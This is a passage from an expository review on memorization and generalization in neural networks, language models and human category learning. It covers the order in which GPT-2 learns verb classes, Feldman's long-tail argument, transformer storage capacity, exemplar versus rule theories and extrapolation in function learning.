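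Suppose the learner has seen each verb with only one word, and two verbs of the same class happened to occur with different words. If k is 0.01, the word seen with a verb gets a probability of 0.092 for that verb, and every other word gets 0.0009. The divergence between the two verbs is 0.059, already far above 0.01. The relative test detects nothing yet, because two verbs from different classes usually differ by the same amount.

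If k is 1, the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001, and the divergence is only 0.00017. The learner needs many more observations before the divergence reaches 0.01, and meanwhile it accumulates observations of the words that a class shares. Once the divergence is, say, 0.002 within classes and 0.004 between them, the relative test can detect the classes even though both figures are still below 0.01.

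Houghton and Kapatsinski also simulated a learner with no random variation, whose estimates move smoothly from equal probabilities for all words to each verb's true probabilities. It showed classes first in 85 percent of runs. Most exceptions came from conditions in which verbs of the same class shared little that distinguished them from the other class and had very uneven preferences for particular words.

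The simulations don't show that GPT-2 is a memorizer. Jian and Manning read their main results off graphs, without a fixed threshold, so Houghton and Kapatsinski had to borrow a threshold of 0.01 from the experiment on sentence structure. They tried other thresholds in two conditions, which made no difference. A rise in a graph also has to be large enough to see, so the same imbalance probably affects the original results. The values of k don't apply to real text either. When some verbs were much more common than others, classes became more likely to come first only at a k of about 3 to 5.

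Houghton and Kapatsinski did not reanalyze GPT-2 because they believed the checkpoints were not public, but Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* gives instructions for downloading them. A fairer test could therefore apply the same kind of criterion, absolute or relative, to both classes and single verbs.

### Whether class and item knowledge can be separated

Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the question has a clear answer for a neural network. Learning how *give* behaves includes learning that recipients follow it. *Give* shares this property with *sell* but not with *go*, so a network that had learned everything about each verb would already have learned what makes the verbs a class. Since the same weights store all of this, there may be no separate class knowledge to learn before or after the individual verbs.

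Even so, experiments can detect a difference between a network and their memorizers. Learning about one verb can change GPT-2's predictions for another, as Kapatsinski found in the experiment on partial pooling, but this never happens in the memorizers. Houghton and Kapatsinski cite this result as a reason why a transformer might resemble a memorizer with a large k, since both give little weight to a few odd observations. But smoothing moves every verb toward the same equal probabilities, while pooling moves a word toward the average of its own group. That average is an abstraction even if no part of the network stores it separately. Houghton and Kapatsinski don't accept pooling as evidence of abstraction, because they think it may simply result from how networks represent similar words.

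Networks may also learn classes first without a special mechanism for them. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyzes a simplified network that learns broad distinctions before narrow ones. Such a network might separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, because the first distinction accounts for more of what it has to learn. If GPT-2 learns in a similar way, Jian and Manning could be right about the order even though their measurements don't establish it.

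### A limit on what generalization can explain

Every verb in Jian and Manning's test appeared in GPT-2's training data, so the test could not show whether the model was generalizing. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) instead compares strings that were in a model's training data with strings that were not. Its artificial language has 60 words in six groups of ten. Each string contains one word from each of groups A to E, in that order, with a word from the sixth group at the beginning or the end. The words from groups A to E can be combined in 100,000 ways. Wang and colleagues trained transformers on half of these combinations and tested them on some of the rest.

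They measured in bits how well a model predicts a string. A string to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a better prediction takes fewer. A model that has learned nothing gives each of the 60 words the same chance at all six positions, for a total of 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in its training data, has to spread its probability evenly over 2 × 10⁶ strings, so each takes log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits. The difference, −14.51 bits, is the most that generalization alone can achieve. A model that does better than this on its training strings must have stored information about which strings they were, which is memorization by definition.

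Early in training, scores for familiar and held-out strings improved together toward the limit in all three models. The smallest, with one layer and eight numbers to represent each word, stayed close to the limit for both kinds of string. The two larger models later passed the limit on familiar strings and got worse on held-out ones. By the end, the middle model gave about 88 percent of familiar strings a higher probability than a typical held-out string, and the largest did so for nearly all of them. The pattern was the same in three runs of each model.

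The larger models gained little by passing the limit, because the training data contained half of all possible strings, and a model that remembered exactly which ones would save only one more bit per string on average. The models reached this stage under conditions that encourage memorization. They went through the training strings 128 times in a million steps, and Wang and colleagues used none of the usual methods for preventing overfitting.

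Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that language models memorize until they run out of capacity and only then begin to generalize. The early results count against that order, at least for this language, but they are weaker evidence for the claim that the models learned categories. The training data included each possible pair of neighboring words thousands of times. A table listing which words had followed each word would therefore also reach −14.51 bits on held-out strings, even though it keeps a separate record for every word, as Houghton and Kapatsinski's learners do.

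Another of their experiments gives better evidence for categories. In a second artificial language, words from group M always came before words from group N, and words from P before words from Q. Wang and colleagues averaged the numbers that a transformer used to represent the 50 M words. They then gave the transformer this average, the prototype of M, as if it were a word, although it had never appeared in training. By step 300, the largest transformer was predicting an N word after the prototype of M and a Q word after the prototype of P. Its predictions changed gradually for points between the two prototypes.

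A table of word pairs has no entry for a prototype, so the early response must have come from something more than separate records. Later in training, the transformer gave N words a very low probability after the prototype of M, although it still predicted them fairly well after real M words. An exemplar model could behave the same way both early and late in training. It would respond to the prototype at first because the prototype is similar to many stored words, but it would stop responding if its sensitivity became so high that only near-exact matches counted.

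### Larger models and other tasks

Together, these studies make it unlikely that networks must memorize examples before they can generalize, but they don't show that networks store classes separately from words. All of them used small models. GPT-2 small has a little over 100 million weights, Wang's transformers were far smaller, and Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that were not neural networks.

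Whether a model memorizes before it generalizes can also depend on its size. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The smaller models that could learn the task solved new problems as soon as they had learned the training problems. Larger ones memorized the training answers first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking.

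Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long each model took to generalize and how long it took to memorize the same amount of random data. Larger models did both faster, but the time for memorizing fell more steeply:

passes needed to memorize ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 × f)

Here f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. Memorizing takes about 3,100 passes through the data if f is 0.5, but only 37 if f is 0.1. The model size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing roughly predicted where grokking began. The relative speed of memorizing and generalizing might also explain why generalization came first in all of Wang's models. A model can learn that grammar from neighboring words, whereas knowing the answer to one division problem is little help in predicting the answer to a similar one.

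The amount of training data matters too. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes an artificial grammar being learned by diffusion models, which are a different kind of network. Their errors on training and held-out strings fell together at first and then diverged, and the time before memorization began grew in proportion to the number of training strings. With fewer than 4,096 strings, the models produced grammatical output only when they started copying their training data.

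On ordinary text, the two processes seem to overlap more. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on a grammar test leveled off around step 5,000, and that by about step 10,000 it was becoming possible to predict which passages a model would memorize. It concludes that memorization and generalization develop in parallel. The difference may arise because Wang's training strings all occurred equally often, while ordinary text repeats some passages many times.

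Larger language models may go through the same stages as GPT-2 small. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including Stanford's GPT-2 models. In all the models, predictions first followed word frequency, then the preceding word, and then increasingly long sequences. But they did not compare classes with single verbs, so the order Jian and Manning reported remains untested in larger models.

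## What memorized training examples do for a network's unseen cases

Networks that do well on new items often memorize much of their training data. Image classifiers typically get 95 to 100 percent of their training images right, including mislabeled ones, even when they get only 50 to 80 percent of new images right. In standard learning theory, this is a fault, because fitting a wrong label doesn't help a network classify other images. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for many kinds of data, a learner has to fit such examples to do as well as possible on new ones.

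### Groups that appear only once

Feldman treats a category like "bird" as a mixture of many subgroups, such as different species photographed from different angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare. Feldman assumes that a learner can't reliably label a subgroup's members until it has seen at least one of them.

Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 photographs and has to choose among ten labels. Common subgroups supply 60 percent of all photographs. Another 30 percent come from 300 uncommon subgroups, each supplying 1 photograph in 1,000. The remaining 10 percent come from 10,000 very rare subgroups, each supplying 1 in 100,000. On average, about 110 of the uncommon subgroups and 99 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once in training.

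If the learner memorizes the single photographs from the 110 uncommon subgroups, it can label their other members, which make up 11 percent of new photographs. Members of the 99 very rare subgroups make up only another 0.1 percent. A learner that ignored all 209 photographs would have to guess the labels of these new photographs and would be right one time in ten, so its accuracy would be about 10 percentage points lower. One photograph doesn't show how common its subgroup is, so the learner can't pick out the 110 useful photographs and has to memorize the 99 nearly useless ones as well.

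Mislabeled photographs raise the same problem. If the training set has many other photographs from the same subgroup, the learner can infer the right label and ignore the wrong one. If the photograph is the only one from its subgroup, the learner has no better evidence than the label it was given.

Feldman proved a general version of this result. In one calculation, there are 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, and the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup, and failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

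The argument also requires that what a learner memorizes about one example carries over to similar items. This is clearly true of the nearest-neighbor rule, and Feldman thought it likely for deep networks.

### Removing the memorized images

Feldman defined how far a learner memorizes a training example as a difference between two probabilities:

memorization = P(right on the example after training with it) − P(right on the example after training without it)

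A typical image has a memorization score near 0, because the network would label it correctly even without training on it. An atypical or mislabeled image can score near 1. A training image's influence on a test image is how much including it in training raises the network's probability of labeling the test image correctly.

Removing one image at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of the images. Each image was therefore missing from the training data of about 30 percent of the networks, which let Feldman and Zhang compute the scores for every image from the same set of networks.

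On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, about 32 percent of training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of randomly chosen images. So the memorized images were somewhat more useful than average, even though some were mislabeled.

Feldman and Zhang also studied CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 categories. They looked for memorized training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, which included 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those 888 were paired with only one training image. Without the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72 to 45 percent, which explains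 nearly all of the overall drop.

A memorized image helped mainly with one or two new images that resembled it, as in an exemplar model when one stored item is much closer to the new item than the rest. The strongest influences came mostly from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which make the benefit look larger than it would be on truly new images. But more than 80 percent of the influences were weaker, and most of those were between similar images from different sources.

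### Later tests of the long-tail argument

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) first tested Feldman's theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) concludes that memorization is critical for learning from data with many rare cases. It also warns that memorization can be harmful when many labels are wrong, and that the theory's assumptions may not fit more typical datasets.

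Removing an image also removes what it taught the network about the general pattern, so Feldman and Zhang's test doesn't isolate the effect of memorization. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept all the images and tried to suppress memorization instead. They gave each training image an extra, random label and trained a small additional layer to predict it from the network's features. Random labels follow no pattern, so the layer can succeed only if the features carry information about individual images. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the layer predicted the correct one about 70 percent of the time. Becker and colleagues then penalized the network whenever the layer succeeded.

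The penalty raised accuracy on new ImageNet images by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 percent, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. It also stopped helping when the researchers trained networks on small parts of ImageNet, although those networks memorized more. In a version of ImageNet where some categories had few images, the penalized network could no longer recognize those categories. These results support Feldman's argument for rare cases, but also suggest that memorization can be harmful where examples are plentiful.

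However, the gain on ImageNet did not come from eliminating memorization. The penalty applied only to the last of twelve layers, and the random labels became easier to predict from some earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalized all twelve layers, memorization fell throughout the network but accuracy on new images did not improve.

Memorized examples can also help with new combinations. Suppose a network is trained to add the values shown in three images, most of them handwritten digits. One unfamiliar symbol appears once in training, with a 2 and a 4, and the total is 11, so it must be worth 5. Another appears once, with two 3s, and the total is 13, so it must be worth 7. A network that has memorized both values can add the two symbols and a 1 to get 13, even if the symbols never appeared together in training. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization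 Through Composition*, ran a similar experiment with symbols that each appeared once in training. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle two such symbols together, provided the networks had memorized the training examples. Networks that processed all three images as one did much worse, so the benefit of memorization depended on the network's design.

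### A rule and its exceptions in one network

Some memorized facts, such as *went* being the past tense of *go*, are almost no help with other cases. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies when one network can both store such facts and learn a rule, and links this question to the debate over the past tense.

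In their model, each training item is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a rule based on whether a weighted sum of the numbers is positive or negative. The rest, a fraction ε, are random "facts". The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. The learner has to recall the random labels of old items and apply the rule to new ones.

A linear model can't do both well, because one that had learned the rule perfectly would get only half of the random labels right. Farné and colleagues showed that kernel regression can. Like Kruschke's ALCOVE, it computes its answer from a weighted sum of similarities to the training items. For their purposes, a simple similarity function can stand in for many others:

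K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

Here ρ measures how alike two items are. It is about 1 for an item and its own stored copy, and close to 0 for two unrelated items. If each item has 10,000 numbers, ρ for two different items is typically about 0.01 or −0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The squared term can therefore store the label of a particular item with little effect on new ones, while the network learns the rule through the linear term, which combines evidence from all the items. Knapp and Anderson's network had only a linear term. MINERVA 2 cubes similarities, which similarly lets its echo reproduce a single trace.

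When the model learns by minimizing squared errors, the best balance between the two terms is:

b ÷ a = π ÷ (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The ratio is 0.94 if 10 percent of the labels are random and 1.45 if 20 percent are. At this balance, the model recalls every fact and applies the rule as accurately as any kernel of this kind can with squared error. If b is smaller, the model needs regularization to learn the rule equally well, and then forgets some of the facts. If b is larger, it recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well. Recalling the facts and learning the rule well therefore requires spare capacity, very little regularization and a similarity function that suits the proportion of facts.

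When there is a lot of data, even the best balance leaves the kernel model less accurate on new items than the best possible method. Quadrupling the training data eventually halves the model's errors, whereas the best possible method would cut them to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network could match that rate and still store the facts.

In another test, on photographs, cats and dogs had their usual labels and served as the rule, while cars had random labels and served as the facts. Kernel models again could do better on one task only by doing worse on the other. Deep networks, which learn their own features, generalized better to new cats and dogs while still recalling the labels of the cars.

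### How much a language model can store

Morris and colleagues measured the storage capacity of transformers by training them on random strings of 64 symbols, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each symbol carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits. No string helps to predict another, so a model that predicts its training strings better than chance must have memorized something about them.

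As the number of strings increased, the amount the models stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 complete strings. Song and Ye used a similar method on their own transformers and got about 0.8 bits per weight, so the figure depends on the model and the training. Both figures measure how much the models stored, and their capacity could be higher.

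Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion weights whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the text's size. Text can't be compressed nearly enough to close this gap, so such a model can't store all of its training examples.

On real text, the models began to predict new passages better only when the training text exceeded their capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for separate examples has to rely on what the examples share. But they compared different models trained on different amounts of text, so their results don't show that a single model memorizes before it generalizes. Wang and colleagues found that small transformers generalized before they memorized.

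Another of their tests shows that reproducing a training passage isn't always recall. They gave models the first half of a passage and checked whether the models completed it exactly. Models trained on very little text completed every training passage. With enough training text, models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so these completions could be due to generalization.

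### Memorized wrong answers that depend on reasoning

Wrong answers in the training data make recall easier to identify, because a model that reproduces one can't have worked it out correctly. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition, with wrong answers for 5 percent of the training problems. For example, the training set might give the sum of 3012 and 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. They tracked the first digit of each answer. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the problems with wrong answers, although it had never seen their correct sums. It learned the wrong answers only later.

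Even then, the network still computed the right answers. On these problems, the researchers decoded the correct first digit from the third of its four layers about 50 percent of the time and the memorized digit about 10 percent of the time. From the last layer, they decoded the correct digit about 0 percent of the time and the memorized digit about 100 percent of the time.

A second task tested whether recall depended on this kind of computation. The model learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" It had to identify the mentor to work out the answer, but it could in principle recall a memorized wrong answer directly from the question. When Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the model's internal activity, it became worse at both working out answers and recalling the wrong ones, so recall relied partly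 on the same steps as reasoning. The effect on recall was smaller.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied image classifiers that had memorized shuffled labels. The classifiers did badly on new images, but simple methods for reading the category from a hidden layer were usually more accurate than the network's own output, sometimes more than twice as accurate. Many of these methods performed about equally well, including some that compared an image with category averages and others that compared it with its nearest training images.

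### When stored patterns merge

Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, treats image-generating models as associative memories to explain how they move from copying training images to creating new ones. In the classic version, which John Hopfield proposed in 1982, a network stores patterns as low points in a landscape. Given a damaged pattern, it moves downhill until it reaches a low point, usually the closest stored pattern. The starting points that lead to a given pattern form its basin of attraction.

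Pham applies this idea to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from training images and then generate images from pure noise by removing it step by step. With little training data, each training image has its own basin, and the model can only copy them. As the training set grows, the basins shrink and new stable states appear that blend several training images.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the patterns are points on a line, and each stored point z adds exp(−2(x − z)²) to the support for position x. The stable states are the low points of the landscape, where support peaks. If the stored points are −1 and 1, the support is 1.00 at each of them and 0.27 halfway between, so there are two separate stable states. If they are −0.4 and 0.4, the support is 1.28 at each and 1.45 at 0. The two basins have merged into one with its stable state at 0, which is not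 a stored point. Larger training sets make such mergers more likely because their items lie closer together.

Pham studied a small diffusion model trained on points from a circle. With two training points, the model reproduced those points. With nine, it also had stable states that matched no training point. With 1,000, the stable states formed a continuous ring, so the model could generate points all around the circle.

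Models trained on four image collections went through similar stages. Between copying training images and producing varied new ones, they repeatedly generated blends that matched no single training image. These blends were most common as copying declined, and larger models needed more data to reach this stage. The number of images counted as blends depends on distance cutoffs that Pham chose, but blends rose and then fell in number in all four collections. They are similar to the unseen dot-pattern prototypes that people mistook for patterns they had already seen, although a blend of a few images need not resemble the average of a whole category.

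Pham also tested text diffusion models on restoring damaged passages. With little training data, the models restored training passages well and unseen ones badly. As the data increased, they got worse on training passages and better on unseen ones, until they did about equally well on both. Even then, they restored some words with great confidence, which Pham takes as a sign that memorization and generalization can coexist within one passage.

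An associative memory can also store a great deal without generalizing well. In *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks*, Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026) studied a network that links each stored cue to a target, such as a sentence to its purpose. The network recalled stored pairs almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new cues was only 58 percent for sentences and 11 percent for matching immune-cell receptors to the molecules they recognize. Both figures were above chance. The researchers attribute the difference between them to how the data were encoded, which determined whether new cues resembled the right stored ones.

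## When success built on stored examples counts as generalization

A network that recalls its stored pairs almost perfectly but gets many new cues wrong has mostly memorized. Exemplar models are harder to classify, because they answer new items well even though they store only old ones. One can call this recall, because each answer is drawn from particular stored items, or generalization, because the answers to new items are correct. One can also reject the question, because correct answers don't show what a learner has stored.

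### The case for each answer

One can argue that an exemplar model only recalls, because its answers can be traced to particular stored items. In the earlier example with two stored items, exchanging their categories reversed the model's answer to a new item. The category name it gives is always one it stored with some item. Similarly, someone who looks up a misspelled word and finds the nearest dictionary entry hasn't worked out what the word means. On this view, similarity only lets more items retrieve a stored answer.

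By the definitions used here, a correct answer to a new item is generalization, even if it is built from stored examples. Rules also get their content from particular examples. Albright and Hayes's program built its rules from pairs such as *miss–missed*, and would have built different rules from other verbs. If depending on examples turned an answer into recall, nobody could generalize from experience. The learner also has to work out which stored examples matter and how much, because memory doesn't already contain an answer for the new item.

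The recall view still makes the testable claim that the learner can only give responses it has already stored. Category experiments can't test this because the correct response is always a label the learner has already stored, but the function-learning experiments described below can.

A long stalemate supports the view that the question is badly posed. David Hume held in the eighteenth century that people think in general terms by calling particular ideas to mind. Collier (2005), in *Hume and cognitive science*, finds this theory plausible but argues that Hume failed to refute the rival theory that people form abstract ideas. Both theories could explain how people think about dogs in general.

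### Barsalou's mimicry argument

Lawrence Barsalou gave a modern version of this argument in 1990. A theory of categorization combines a claim about what people store with a claim about how they use it, and its predictions depend on both. A theorist who is free to change the processing can therefore make exemplar and abstraction theories predict the same answers. Hintzman's MINERVA 2, for example, produces a prototype from separate traces.

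A summary can match an exemplar model's answers if it contains enough detail. Suppose category A contains 111, 100, 010 and 001, and category B contains 000, 011, 101 and 110. In both categories, each feature has the value 1 half the time, and any two features show each of their four combinations equally often. A summary that records only these frequencies is identical for both categories, so it can't be used to distinguish them, whereas an exemplar model can. But if the summary also records how often each combination of three values occurs, it contains everything needed to calculate the exemplar model's answers.

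Such a complete summary is arguably no longer an abstraction. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) reply to Barsalou that an abstraction must lose some information about the items it covers, and that one which lost nothing could not be used to generalize. The second claim seems too strong, since exemplar models generalize from complete records using a similarity function.

Barsalou's argument applies to classes of theories whose processing can vary freely, but models with fixed processing make different predictions, as the context model and prototype models do for items 1010 and 1110. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* reports that experiments can distinguish rule use from exemplar use, and that people use rules when items are easy to confuse and exemplars when items are distinct.

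Researchers can also use evidence other than people's choices, since two processes that lead to the same choice may take different amounts of time or produce different brain activity, as in the scans by Mack and colleagues. Hahn and Chater add that rules and similarity can differ in how a learner acquires them, how easily the learner can change them, and how well they work with noisy input. Such evidence can rule out a particular combination of storage and processing, though a theorist may then propose another.

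### An exemplar model without stored exemplars

Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, derived the GCM's formula from a model of the brain that never retrieves a memory of an example. The model has a large set of sensory cells, each tuned to a different stimulus. A cell responds most to its own stimulus, and its response to other stimuli falls with distance exactly as similarity does in the GCM. The model also has one cell for each category in its striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives input from nearly all of the cortex. Every sensory cell connects to every one of these striatal cells. After a correct answer, dopamine strengthens the connections between the active sensory cells and the striatal cell for the chosen category.

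Suppose the stimuli are the numbers 0 to 3, and each has a sensory cell whose response is 1 to its own number, 0.2 to a number one step away and 0.04 to a number two steps away. Training presents 0 and 1 as members of A and 3 as a member of B. The cell for 2 responds weakly to each, so its connection to A grows to 0.24 (0.04 from 0 and 0.2 from 1) and its connection to B grows to 0.2. When 2 later appears, the model answers A with probability 0.24 ÷ 0.44, or 0.55. The GCM gives the same probability, but it adds up the similarities when 2 appears, whereas this model adds them up during training.

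The connection doesn't record which examples produced it, since six presentations of 0 would also have raised it to 0.24. MINERVA 2 seemed to need separate traces because it cubes each similarity before adding the results. Ashby and Rosedahl's model doesn't need separate traces because it has a cell for every stimulus a person can distinguish, so training can update the answer to each one in advance.

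An exact match with the GCM requires some unrealistic assumptions, such as that errors never change a connection. Ashby and Rosedahl therefore simulated a more realistic version on the four category structures from Nosofsky's experiment with semicircles. The exact version's predictions accounted for 95.5 to 99.9 percent of the variation in the realistic version's predictions.

They argue that their model also explains findings that are hard to explain if people retrieve stored examples. When categories require people to combine several dimensions in a way they can't easily put into words, people learn better if feedback comes half a second after their answer than if it comes immediately or after one second. Delays of 2.5 seconds or more almost eliminate this learning, but delays of up to 10 seconds don't affect the learning of simple rules. Dopamine's effect on striatal connections is similarly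 sensitive to timing. Even when experimenters assign items to categories at random, so that people seemingly have to memorize them, brain scans show activity in the striatum but usually not in the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events.

These findings support a role for the striatum but don't show that its connections add up similarities in exactly this way. People may also remember individual items without using those memories to classify. Because the two versions predict the same choices, a good fit between the GCM and people's choices can't show that people store examples separately.

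### Do rules and similarity differ in kind?

Rules and similarity can also be expressed in terms of each other. A similarity function is a kind of rule, and any rule becomes a measure of similarity if we treat two items as identical when the rule gives the same answer for both and as completely different when it doesn't.

Hahn and Chater argue that applying a rule differs from comparing with a stored example in how the learner matches a new item to stored knowledge. A learner applying the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" must match the animal exactly to a condition that leaves out most of its features. A learner comparing the animal with a remembered dog needs only a partial match, but the stored description is as detailed as the description of the new animal. Because the match can be exact or partial, and the stored description can be less detailed than the new one or equally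 detailed, there are four possible combinations.

| Match required | Stored description as detailed as the new item | Stored description more abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Memory bank, which can't generalize | Rule |
| Partial | Exemplar model | Prototype as a list of typical features |

On this account, a learner follows a rule only if it contains a representation of the rule that affects what it does. Planets move in accordance with Newton's laws but contain no representation of them, so they don't follow them as rules. Similarly, similar rocks make similar splashes without any comparison taking place. Hahn and Chater conclude that standard neural networks use neither rules nor similarity in this sense. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs because they cause similar activity in the network, which doesn't match the input with anything it has stored.

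Emmanuel Pothos proposed in 2005 that rules and similarity are two ends of one scale. A judgment is rule-like if it depends on only a few of an item's relevant properties, and similarity-like if it depends about equally on most of them. Judging whether an object is red requires considering one property, while judging whether it is a telephone requires considering many. The score that Dasgupta and colleagues used for networks measures much the same thing.

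In *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, Hahn (2005) objected that Pothos had defined rules by a consequence of using them. For example, the earlier exemplar model that attended almost only to color would count as rule-based on Pothos's scale. The scale is useful for describing a learner's answers, but Hahn and Chater's distinction concerns how the learner produces them, which the answers may not reveal.

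Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* treats rule-based and similarity-based generalization as special cases of Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs possible categories by how well they explain the examples. Suppose someone has drawn numbers at random from either the 50 even numbers up to 100 or the six powers of two from 2 to 64. If the two categories were equally likely beforehand, seeing 16 makes the powers of two 8.3 times as likely as the even numbers. Seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 makes them about 4,800 times as likely. The learner's answers to new numbers are graded after one example, because several categories are still plausible, but after four, one category dominates and the learner appears to follow a rule.

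### Block's lookup machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that contains a list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and returns the next line. Block argued that such a machine could converse like a person without being intelligent, because its programmers would have worked out all the replies beforehand. Freeborn notes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) that critics sometimes call language models "blockheads".

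The machine is a memory bank in Hahn and Chater's sense, so it cannot respond to a remark that is not on its list. It can seem to handle new remarks only because the list already includes them. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, a list covering ten turns would need 10³⁰ conversations.

An exemplar model can give a graded answer to an input it hasn't stored because it has a similarity function. Without a useful one, it can handle new inputs almost as poorly as Block's machine. For example, if ALCOVE's sensitivity is so high that only an exact match activates a stored item, a new item produces almost no output for any category, and the model has to guess.

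Morris and colleagues estimate that large language models don't have room to store all their training text, so the models can't rely on looking all of it up. They could still look up some passages and handle the rest another way.

### Learning part of a function

In experiments on function learning, the right answer to a new item can lie outside the range of the stored answers. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, had 108 students learn how the amount of an invented substance affects a person's arousal. On each of 200 trials, the students saw an amount, predicted the arousal on a scale from 0 to 250, and then saw the correct value. The training amounts ran only from 30 to 70. In the test, the students got no feedback and predicted the arousal for 45 new amounts, 15 below the training range, 15 within it and 15 above it.

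For one group, the correct arousal for an amount x was 2.2x + 30, and arousal in training ranged from 96 to 184. A simple exemplar model predicts an average of the stored responses, giving more weight to those from similar items. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so the model can never predict more than 184, even for an amount of 100, where the correct arousal is 250.

The students had no such limit. Within the training range, their answers were off by 3.2 units on average, close to the 2.4 units at the end of training. Outside the range, everyone who had learned the straight line or an exponential curve continued in the right direction, though answers fell somewhat short of the line and were too high for the curve.

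A third group learned the curve y = 210 − (x − 50)² ÷ 12, which peaks at x = 50 and falls on both sides. Of these 36 students, 29 continued the fall beyond both ends of the training range, five did so only beyond the low end, and two didn't extrapolate. Those two mostly repeated responses learned in training, as the recall view predicts. Their answers within the training range had not set them apart from the others.

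DeLosh and colleagues compared four models. Two learned formulas, but neither reproduced people's errors outside the training range. One gave the correct answers there for the straight line and the third group's curve, and the other made different errors from people's. A network based on ALCOVE hardly extrapolated, even with a much broader similarity function than the one that fitted the training data. A combined model called EXAM matched people best. It also stores examples, but it responds to a new item by finding the nearest stored one, calculating the slope from neighboring examples, and continuing in a straight line.

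On the third group's curve, the correct answers are about 191 for 65 and 177 for 70, a slope of about −2.9. Extending that line to 100 gives 89, but the correct answer is about 2. The 29 students who extrapolated at both ends averaged 81 at the upper end, so their errors were much like EXAM's. *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation* (McDaniel and Busemeyer, 2005) again found that EXAM performed best in later tests.

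EXAM needs no stored formula because it computes an abstraction, the slope, only when a new item requires one, much as MINERVA 2 computes a prototype. The experiments therefore show that adding up similarities isn't enough to explain what people do, but they don't rule out extrapolation from stored examples.

Categories with exceptions provide similar but more disputed evidence. Erickson and Kruschke studied them in *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions* (1996) and then in better-known experiments in 1998. In the 1998 experiments, a new item's closeness to an exception barely affected people's answers, but it mattered much more once Nosofsky and Johansen removed the numbers from the display. *Rule-based extrapolation* (2008) reported another experiment in which people applied the rule to new items that most resembled an exception, but by then other researchers had proposed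 an exemplar model that could explain more of this behavior.

### Where networks differ from exemplar models

Exemplar models normally start with features that a researcher has chosen or derived from people's judgments. Attention weights can change how much each feature counts toward similarity, which is a form of abstraction, but they can't create new features. A deep network builds its own features from the training examples, so those examples determine both what counts as similar and which answers similar items should get. If a network's late layer puts all dogs close together, much of the generalizing has happened before any comparison with stored dogs.

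Networks also don't store each item as a separate trace. A researcher can delete one item from an exemplar model and recalculate its answer immediately. The most direct equivalent for a network is to retrain it without the item, which is why Feldman and Zhang needed thousands of networks to measure the influence of single images. Houghton and Kapatsinski raise the same difficulty when they question whether knowledge of a word is separable from knowledge of its class.

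Medin and Schaffer's participants learned only nine items, so anyone can see which test items are new and which old ones they resemble. A large language model may learn from terabytes of text, so researchers have to search for exact copies of test items and may miss close paraphrases. Results from small experiments may also not carry over, because more data can change how a network behaves, as when Pham's image generators moved from copying to blending.

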